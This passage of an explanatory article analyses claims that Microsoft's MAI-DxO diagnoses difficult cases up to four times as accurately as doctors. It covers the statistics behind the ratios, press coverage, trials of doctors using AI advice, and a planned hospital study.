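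The ratio of MAI-DxO's accuracy to the doctors' fell from 2.3 on the NEJM cases to 1.7 on the emergency cases, mainly because the doctors did better on those. Because the ratio divides by the doctors' score, it tends to be largest on the cases doctors find hardest. On cases that doctors get right 90% of the time, even a perfect system would have a ratio of only about 1.1.

The ratio can fall even when the AI improves. Between the preprint and the *Science* version, MAI-DxO's score rose by 3.3 points and its lead over the closed-book doctors grew slightly. But the accuracy ratio fell from 4.0 to 3.7 because the doctors' average rose by 2.4 points, which is a large change relative to a denominator of only about 20.

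Two hypothetical changes to the open-book result show how much the choice of cases matters. The first adds an equal number of easy cases that every doctor and the AI would solve. The second instead adds an equal number of impossible cases that nobody would solve.

| Set of cases | Doctors | MAI-DxO | Accuracy ratio | Difference in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEJM cases, open-book | 36.1% | 83.2% | 2.3 | 47.1 | 3.8 |
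| With as many easy cases added | 68.1% | 91.6% | 1.3 | 23.6 | 3.8 |
| With as many impossible cases added | 18.1% | 41.6% | 2.3 | 23.6 | 1.4 |

In this example, adding easy cases cuts the accuracy ratio from 2.3 to 1.3, and adding impossible ones cuts the error ratio from 3.8 to 1.4, even though neither the doctors nor the AI became better or worse. The difference in percentage points halves both times because the AI has no advantage on half the cases in each new set.

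Each of these figures depends on the cases used, so "four times as accurate as doctors" needs a description of those cases. The NEJM series consists of cases chosen for being difficult, and an accuracy ratio can grow large on difficult cases. An ordinary family practice is closer to the set with easy cases added, so the ratio there would probably be much nearer to 1.

### What each measure tells a patient

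Nobody has shown that the test scores carry over to real care. If they did, open-book doctors would correctly diagnose about 36 of 100 patients with illnesses like those in the NEJM cases, and MAI-DxO about 83.

The difference in percentage points is the number of extra patients per 100 who would get the right diagnosis. Here that is 47, or about one in two. Compared with the closed-book doctors, it would be 61. Among emergency patients, it would be about 34, or one in three. This is the most useful figure for someone deciding whether a tool is worth having, because they can weigh it against the tool's cost and any harm it does.

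The accuracy ratio shows only how many times more likely a patient is to get the right diagnosis, not how likely that was to begin with. Improvements from 1% to 4% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but the first means three more correct diagnoses per 100 patients and the second means 60 more.

The error ratio suits a patient who is mainly worried about a wrong diagnosis. Out of 100 such patients, about 64 would get one from the open-book doctors and 17 from MAI-DxO, a ratio of 3.8. The ratio is 4.6 for the closed-book doctors and 2.7 for the emergency cases. Its weakness is the opposite of the accuracy ratio's, since it can be large when both sides are nearly always right. Going from 96% to 99% correct cuts errors to a quarter, but again helps only three patients in 100.

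By coincidence, the accuracy ratio and the error ratio were both 4.0 in the preprint. The doctors got about 20% right and the AI got about 20% wrong, so both ratios are roughly 80 divided by 20. Microsoft could also have claimed in 2025 that its system made a quarter as many mistakes as the doctors. In the *Science* version, the error ratio would be more flattering to the system, since it stays at 3.8 even when the doctors have references.

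That makes the error ratio a better basis than the accuracy ratio for a claim of "nearly four times", if the claim is about mistakes. The claim would still need to specify the cases. All three measures count every wrong answer the same, whether the doctor named a closely related disease or something that would have led to dangerous treatment.

### How precise are the figures?

The preprint's average of 19.9% comes from 764 diagnoses. If these were independent of one another, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.8 percentage points either way.

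They aren't independent, because they came from only 21 doctors and 56 cases. A good doctor tends to do well on many cases, and if one generalist misses a disease, most of the others probably will too. Once 13 generalists have missed an obscure tumor, a fourteenth miss adds little information about how generalists do on other cases. Statisticians call this clustering, and it makes the true margin wider than the simple one.

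#### An illustration

How much wider depends on how much the doctors and the cases differ. The two spreads below are assumptions for the sake of illustration, not figures from the preprint:

- The doctors' underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 9 points. This is a little below the 11 or so that the best doctor's 41% would suggest, since part of the spread in the doctors' scores is luck.
- The share of generalists who would solve a given case has a standard deviation of 25 points. That would fit a set with many cases that almost nobody solves and a few that most doctors do.

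When answers are right 19.9% of the time, the variance of a single answer is 19.9 × 80.1, or about 1,594 in squared percentage points. Differences between doctors account for 9², or 81 of this, and differences between cases for 25², or 625. The remaining 888 is the unpredictable part of each answer. Each part averages out over a different number of things: 21 doctors, 56 cases and 764 answers. If the answers were spread evenly, the margin of error would be:

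1.96 × √(81/21 + 625/56 + 888/764) ≈ 7.9 points

This is nearly three times the simple margin. On these assumptions, the 764 answers carry about as much information as 100 independent ones. Most of the extra uncertainty comes from the cases, because 56 is a small sample of all the difficult cases the journal might have published. If the estimate is only of how generalists do on these 56 cases, the middle term drops out and the margin is about 4.4 points.

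With the wider margin, the doctors' true average could plausibly be between 12% and 28%. MAI-DxO's 79.9% is 6.7 times the low end and 2.9 times the high end, so "four times" is much less precise than it sounds, even for the comparison it describes. The lead in percentage points is more stable, ranging from 52 to 68.

#### Could clustering close the gap?

Clustering could not close a gap this large. Suppose, in the extreme case, that each doctor's answers together carried only as much information as one answer, so that the study effectively had only 21 answers. The plausible range for the doctors' score would then extend up to about 40%, still half of the system's score. The small sample that Carvalho and colleagues criticize therefore doesn't threaten the main result.

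The press reports don't give the number of doctors behind the 36.1%, so nobody can do the same calculation for the open-book arm without more information from the study. But MAI-DxO's own score has a margin of about 4 points on 304 cases, so the remaining difference of 47 points could be due to chance only if the entire open-book arm contained no more information than a handful of independent answers. The 34-point lead in the emergency comparison could be due to chance only if the data were equivalent to fewer than about 10 independent answers.

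These margins account only for chance variation in which doctors and cases ended up in the study, not for anything that shifted every doctor's score in the same direction, such as having to type each question or having no colleague to ask.

### How the press worded it

Most English-language coverage in October 2026 used the smaller multiple. Reuters opens its story by describing the tool as more than twice as accurate as general physicians at solving complex medical cases. It later specifies that those physicians used textbooks and the internet, but doesn't mention that they worked alone.

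Revell (2026) kept two of the qualifications in the headline, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*. Landymore left both out of his headline, which compares the AI with "real doctors," but in the article he reports that the AI scored over twice as high as generalist physicians and identifies the NEJM figure as the score of doctors with references.

The table shows how six reports first put the comparison in their main text or summary.

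| Report | Multiple | Doctors | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | More than twice | General physicians | Complex medical cases |
| Revell | More than twice | General physicians | Complex cases |
| Landymore | Over twice | Generalist physicians | Patients, with no mention of difficulty |
| Сизов | More than twice | General practitioners | Complex cases in a simulation |
| Ummid | Up to four times | Generalist doctors | Complex conditions in controlled tests |
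| Spider's Web | Up to four times | Primary care doctors | Not specified |

None of these opening descriptions mentions that the doctors worked alone, although Сизов says so further down. All six identify the doctors as generalists of some kind. The headlines are less precise, and Ummid's shortens "generalist doctors" to "doctors."

Both reports with the larger multiple also give the 36% and 22% scores and explain which doctors had references. Readers have to go past the headline to work out where "four times" came from.

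International Business Times avoided the problem by giving the system's 83% and the 36% for "doctors using references" in its headline instead of a multiple. The two rates take barely more space, and they also show that the system and the doctors both got some cases wrong. Fox News used no figure in its headline but called the test simulated.

### Is "up to four times" fair?

The best defense of the phrase is that "up to" marks a maximum, and Microsoft's system did score nearly four times as high as doctors tested without references. In every comparison in the *Science* version, including those with smaller multiples, MAI-DxO was more than 33 points ahead of the doctors and made well under half as many mistakes. Someone who hears "four times" and concludes that the AI did far better than the doctors on this test has understood the main result.

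Even for a patient who depends on one family doctor, the appropriate multiple on the NEJM cases is 2.3, because that doctor can usually look things up. Lone generalists are arguably the right comparison for many patients, since someone who can't get an appointment with a specialist may well depend on one. Сизов reports that Dominic King of Microsoft told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in health care is the growing gap between the demand for medical expertise and the supply.

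The "up to" in "up to four times" mainly reflects variation in the doctors' score. People expect the phrase to describe variation in the product, as with a battery that lasts up to 20 hours in good conditions. MAI-DxO's score hardly varied, from 80.3% on the emergency cases to 83.2% on the NEJM cases. The doctors' score varied a great deal, and the multiple was highest where they did worst, under a rule that barred them from looking anything up. Part of the "four times" therefore measures what doctors lose under that restriction.

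The short version of the claim also omits that the doctors were generalists, that they worked alone and without references, and that the cases were difficult. Microsoft chose generalists because the cases span so many specialties, but the short version should still include that detail.

Two of these facts change the multiple within the study itself. It falls from 3.7 to 2.3 when the doctors have references, and to 1.7 when the cases are emergency admissions rather than the journal's puzzles, although different doctors may have worked on the emergency cases. The Stack raised the issue of difficulty in 2025, asking in a subheading whether the system was finding zebras rather than recognizing horses. "Zebra" is medical slang for a rare diagnosis, from the advice that a doctor who hears hoofbeats should think of horses first.

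Nobody has measured the effect of the other two. Rough estimates from Barnett's study suggest that pooling nine doctors' answers could raise the open-book score to between 59% and 75%, which would reduce the multiple to between 1.4 and 1.1. Working alone could therefore affect the multiple as much as working without references. There isn't even a rough estimate for specialists that fits this test.

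An accurate version of the claim is that, on difficult published cases, MAI-DxO was nearly four times as accurate as generalists working alone without references, and a little over twice as accurate as generalists working alone who could look things up.

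## Doctors using AI, and tests in real hospitals

Microsoft tested the doctors and MAI-DxO separately. In a hospital, a doctor would more likely consult the system and then decide what to do with its advice. Carvalho and colleagues therefore argue that whether AI outperforms doctors is the wrong question to ask.

### Why the separate scores don't predict the combined one

On the NEJM cases, the open-book doctors scored 36.1% and MAI-DxO scored 83.2%. As an illustration, if a doctor's chance of solving a case did not depend on whether the system solved it, then out of 100 cases, both would be right on about 30, only MAI-DxO on 53, only the doctor on 6, and neither on 11.

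A doctor who always accepted the system's answer would then score 83%, and one who always ignored it would stay at 36%. A doctor who could tell which answer was right whenever their own differed from the system's would score 89%. One who chose wrongly every time the answers differed would score 30%, which is worse than having no AI.

Real doctors would fall somewhere in between, depending on how often they reject good advice or accept bad advice, and on how clearly the system presents it. Microsoft's published comparisons don't include doctors who had seen MAI-DxO's answers, so they provide no evidence on these factors.

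### What a better trial would compare

A trial could measure what the AI adds by randomly assigning doctors to two groups. One group would work with its usual resources, including references, records and colleagues, and the other would have those plus the AI. The researchers would also have to record which doctors in the first group used a chatbot, since some doctors now routinely use one.

The trial should count missed diagnoses and false alarms. It should also measure how long patients wait for the right diagnosis, and whether they are harmed by the disease, by unnecessary procedures or by the wrong treatment. SDBench stops when the test-taker gives a diagnosis, so it can't measure delay or harm.

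Breast screening already has a trial of roughly this kind, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Researchers in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each scan, or to screening supported by an AI that analyzes images. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the standard group. In an early analysis of 80,000 women, the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

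The researchers then counted the cancers found between screenings, since screening had missed some of them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI was missing many more cancers. Even this trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

Sánchez found nothing comparable for open-ended diagnosis, where a doctor has to work out what is wrong from a patient's whole story. One reason may be that such a trial would have to be large. Sánchez cites an estimate that about 5% of US outpatients experience a diagnostic error. A trial would need about 6,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4%, and more if it randomized doctors instead of patients.

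### What happens when doctors get AI advice

In several smaller experiments, doctors received written cases and access to a language model. These experiments can't measure harm to patients, but they show how doctors use the model's advice.

#### A longer list but not a better first choice

McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, tested a Google model called AMIE on 302 NEJM conference cases. Two of 20 US internists read each case, and each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and other references, while the other could also use AMIE.

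| Who made the list | Correct diagnosis in the top ten | Correct diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, no help | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE and search | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

AMIE helped doctors get the right disease onto their lists. In the AMIE group, 73 lists gained the correct diagnosis after the doctor used AMIE and 11 lost it. In the search group, 37 gained it and 12 lost it. Subtracting the net gains from the final scores gives a starting accuracy of about 31% for the AMIE group and 36% for the search group. Accuracy therefore rose by about 20 percentage points with AMIE and about 8 with search, a bigger difference than the one between the final scores.

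But AMIE made almost no difference to the doctors' first choice, the measure closest to SDBench's single final answer. Doctors with AMIE put the right disease first in 25.2% of cases, less than one percentage point more than doctors with search alone. AMIE's own first suggestion was right in only 29.2% of cases, so doctors had good reason not to adopt it automatically. GPT-5's single answer is correct far more often, so repeating the study with a current model could give quite different results.

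The doctors also did worse with AMIE than AMIE did alone, which suggests they left out some correct diagnoses that were on its lists. Limiting AMIE to lists as short as the doctors' barely changed its score, so list length doesn't explain the difference.

An earlier preprint of the study, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2023), reports that when doctors in a pilot asked the model about test results that weren't in the case, it made them up. The researchers therefore warned doctors in the main study not to ask such questions. In a clinic, a doctor could mistake an invented result for a real one.

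#### A trial where GPT-4 added little

In a randomized trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Twenty-six were attending physicians and 24 were residents, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. All had their usual resources, and half also had GPT-4. Under a marking guide, physicians earned credit for the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next tests.

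The doctors' median score was 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, Sánchez reports. The adjusted difference between the two groups was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 could have helped the doctors a great deal, but it gave them little or no benefit.

The trial didn't establish why the doctors didn't benefit more from GPT-4. They may have asked it narrow questions instead of giving it the whole case, or they may have trusted their own judgment when GPT-4 disagreed. GPT-4's high score when working alone was a poor guide to how much it would help doctors.

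GPT-4 helped somewhat more in another trial, where 92 physicians made decisions about managing patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). Doctors with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case, which would be a real drawback in a busy clinic.

#### A trial where AI helped but made doctors overconfident

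The largest benefit comes from a trial on rare diseases. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model called RaDaR. Each physician had five cases from their own department to diagnose, and 76 physicians finished.

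Without help, both groups got 12% or 13% right. With help, the internet group got 28.0% right and the RaDaR group 49.4%, a difference of 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.2 to 31.7). Both groups took just under four minutes per case.

These doctors may have benefited more than the doctors in Goh's study because they started with little idea of the answer. A doctor who is doing well has less to gain from a suggestion and more reason to reject it. The NEJM cases are closer to Chen's in this respect, so a system as accurate as MAI-DxO could plausibly help generalists a lot with them.

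Chen and colleagues also asked the doctors how confident they were. Doctors in the RaDaR group were highly confident in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the internet group. The table combines these shares with the accuracy figures.

| Result per 100 cases | Internet alone | Internet plus RaDaR |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 28 | 49 |
| Wrong, with high confidence | 20 | 33 |
| Wrong, with lower confidence | 53 | 17 |

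(The columns don't all add up to 100 because of rounding.)

The RaDaR group made fewer mistakes overall but was confident about more of them. This could matter for patients, because a doctor who is unsure may order another test or refer the patient, while a confident one may start treatment. Whether patients would be better off with 21 more correct diagnoses and 13 more confident mistakes depends on what happens after the diagnosis, which a test on written cases can't measure. All the patients also had a rare disease, so the trial couldn't measure false alarms.

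The researchers separately estimated how much delay the model might prevent. They ran RaDaR on the records of 113 patients, visit by visit, and looked for the first visit at which it listed the correct disease. In 61% of patients, RaDaR listed the disease before the doctors' notes first mentioned it, and the average lead was just under two months. But RaDaR could list up to ten diseases each time, and nobody acted on its lists. Doctors who saw the lists might not have picked out the right disease any sooner, or might have ordered tests for several wrong ones.

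#### When doctors trust the wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions and then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The sources strongly affected whether the doctors followed the advice. When a doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The groups are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

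Doctors also rejected good advice, keeping their answer 36% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. They adopted correct advice much more often when they thought a source supported it. Adding sources to an AI's answer can therefore make doctors more accurate on average while making its mistakes harder to catch.

The study had no group that took a second look without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again. The study is still a reason to examine MAI-DxO's wrong answers as well as its score. The system is wrong on about 17% of the NEJM cases, and SDBench doesn't measure how persuasive those wrong diagnoses would be to a doctor.

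The way an AI presents its advice can matter even when it gives no sources. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which doctors who saw a model's standard answer scored 5.0 points higher than doctors without AI, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses scored 2.5 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers found that the format of the advice had a large effect. MAI-DxO could therefore help doctors more or less depending on how much of the virtual panel's reasoning they see.

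### Real emergency patients in Brodeur's study

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors with AI on real patients' records. It was first released as a preprint, and *Science* published the work on April 30, 2026. One of the researchers, Eric Horvitz, works at Microsoft, but most work at universities and hospitals.

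The preprint tested OpenAI's o1 models, which are older than GPT-5, in several experiments. Some of the experiments reused doctors' scores from earlier studies, including Goh's. On NEJM conference cases, the preprint compared the model with other AI systems instead of doctors, so it provides no second human baseline for Microsoft's hardest cases.

The emergency experiment did involve doctors. In the preprint, the researchers randomly selected patients admitted through the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston over two weeks. They used the records of 79 patients at three stages: the nurse's first assessment, the emergency doctor's evaluation, and admission to a ward or intensive care.

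Two board-certified internists read the notes from each stage and listed up to five diagnoses. The model got the same notes. Two other internists first worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the full record, including later visits, and then marked the lists without knowing which came from a doctor. A list counted as correct if it included the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

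| Stage (preprint, 79 patients) | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's first assessment | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's evaluation | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The *Science* version has 76 patients. At the first stage, o1 scored 67.1% and the two physicians scored 50.0% and 55.3%, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Semafor reported o1's score as 67% and the better physician's as 55%.

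The model's lead was largest when there was little information and smallest at admission, when it was ahead of the better physician by only three patients out of 79. That difference could easily be chance. With only two physicians, the study can't show how a typical internist would do. The two differed by 6 to 10 points, about as much as the better one differed from the model.

#### How this baseline differs from Microsoft's

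The table uses the preprint of each study, since those describe the doctors in most detail.

| | Brodeur's emergency experiment | Microsoft's NEJM comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2 internists | 21 generalists, mostly in primary care |
| Patients | 79 randomly selected emergency admissions | 56 published cases, chosen by the journal for teaching |
| Information | Notes that hospital staff had already written | Two or three sentences, then replies to the doctor's own questions and test orders |
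| Answer | Up to five diagnoses | One diagnosis |
| Marking | Two physicians who didn't know the source | A language model |
| Doctors' score | 48% to 76%, depending on the doctor and stage | 19.9% |

The doctors in Brodeur's study had an easier task than those in Microsoft's in nearly every respect. They didn't have to decide what to ask, and they could list several diagnoses. Their higher scores therefore don't mean they were better doctors.

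The experiment is better evidence about interpreting real notes, which can be incomplete or badly organized, while Microsoft's test is better evidence about gathering information, at least in a simulation. The doctors didn't see the patients in either study, and neither study tested a doctor and an AI working together.

Adam Rodman, an internist at Beth Israel Deaconess and one of the senior researchers, expressed a similar caution when interviewed for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026). He said the study validated the models' diagnostic performance on real clinical data, but that this "does not mean that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care." Emergency doctors often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and they can sometimes make those decisions well without yet knowing the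 exact diagnosis.

David Reich, chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, had no part in the study. He told NPR that the model was quite accurate and possibly ready for use, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*. He saw the open question as how to fit it into doctors' work in a way that improves care.

### Microsoft's planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess

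Microsoft intends to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital. EconoTimes describes a prospective study, which will enroll patients and follow a plan set in advance instead of using old records. Patients will interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent evaluations.

Reports differ on whether the hospital study has begun. The French technology site Begeek wrote under the headline of *DxO* (2026) that the real test was starting now, in hospital, but its summary of the same article says Microsoft is planning the study. EconoTimes, also writing on October 24, 2026, reported that the study was planned and that Microsoft had given no start date. The study had therefore probably not begun by then, and "starting now" probably just meant that it was the next step.

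The study would replace the Gatekeeper with real patients. Rodman thinks language models are very good at collecting information from patients in conversation, but much worse at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining a patient or calling other people for information. The Beth Israel study could directly test how well MAI-DxO collects information in conversation. The press reports don't mention whether MAI-DxO will be able to request tests, so the study may not repeat the part of SDBench where the system orders scans and biopsies.

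#### Who decides which diagnosis is right?

The planned comparison with physicians leaves open whether MAI-DxO or the physician is right when they disagree. If they agreed on 75 out of 100 patients, the agreement rate would be 75% whether the system or the physician was right about most of the other 25.

Treating the physician's diagnosis as correct would have the same drawback as relying on discharge summaries for the emergency cases. The researchers would need to establish the correct diagnosis independently, for example from a later biopsy or a review of the patient's next few months. Brodeur's reviewers used later visits for this, and the same method could work here.

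#### Which gaps could the study fill?

The table assumes that physicians see patients as they normally would, without first seeing MAI-DxO's assessment. This is the most natural reading of "independent evaluations."

| Gap in Microsoft's comparison | Could the Beth Israel study fill it? |
|---|---|
| Doctors typed questions to a simulator | Yes, if they talk to and examine the patients |
| Doctors had no colleagues to consult | Yes, if the study lets them ask for help as usual |
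| The Gatekeeper invented some findings | Yes, for what patients report about themselves |
| Every NEJM patient was ill | Yes, if it includes patients with minor complaints and follows them up |
| Few people have diseases as puzzling as the NEJM cases | Only with a very large number of patients |
| Nobody tested doctors who use MAI-DxO | No |
| Nobody measured patients' outcomes | No, if the system's assessment doesn't affect their care |

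A test in a real hospital may be most useful for measuring false alarms, because a few hundred ordinary patients could be enough for a reasonable first estimate of their rate. If 300 patients had nothing serious wrong and the system raised a false alarm in 10% of them, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points.

The study is unlikely to show how well the system diagnoses rare diseases in practice. If one patient in 100 (an invented figure) had a case as difficult as the NEJM ones, a study of 500 patients would include about five such cases. The study would also add less variety than one at another hospital, because Microsoft's emergency cases and Brodeur's patients also came from Beth Israel Deaconess.

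Keeping the system's advice from the physicians makes sense for an early study because wrong suggestions can't mislead them, but it also prevents good advice from helping anyone. To measure the effect on patients, a later trial would have to show MAI-DxO's assessments to a randomly chosen group of doctors, withhold them from another group, and follow what happened to both groups' patients.
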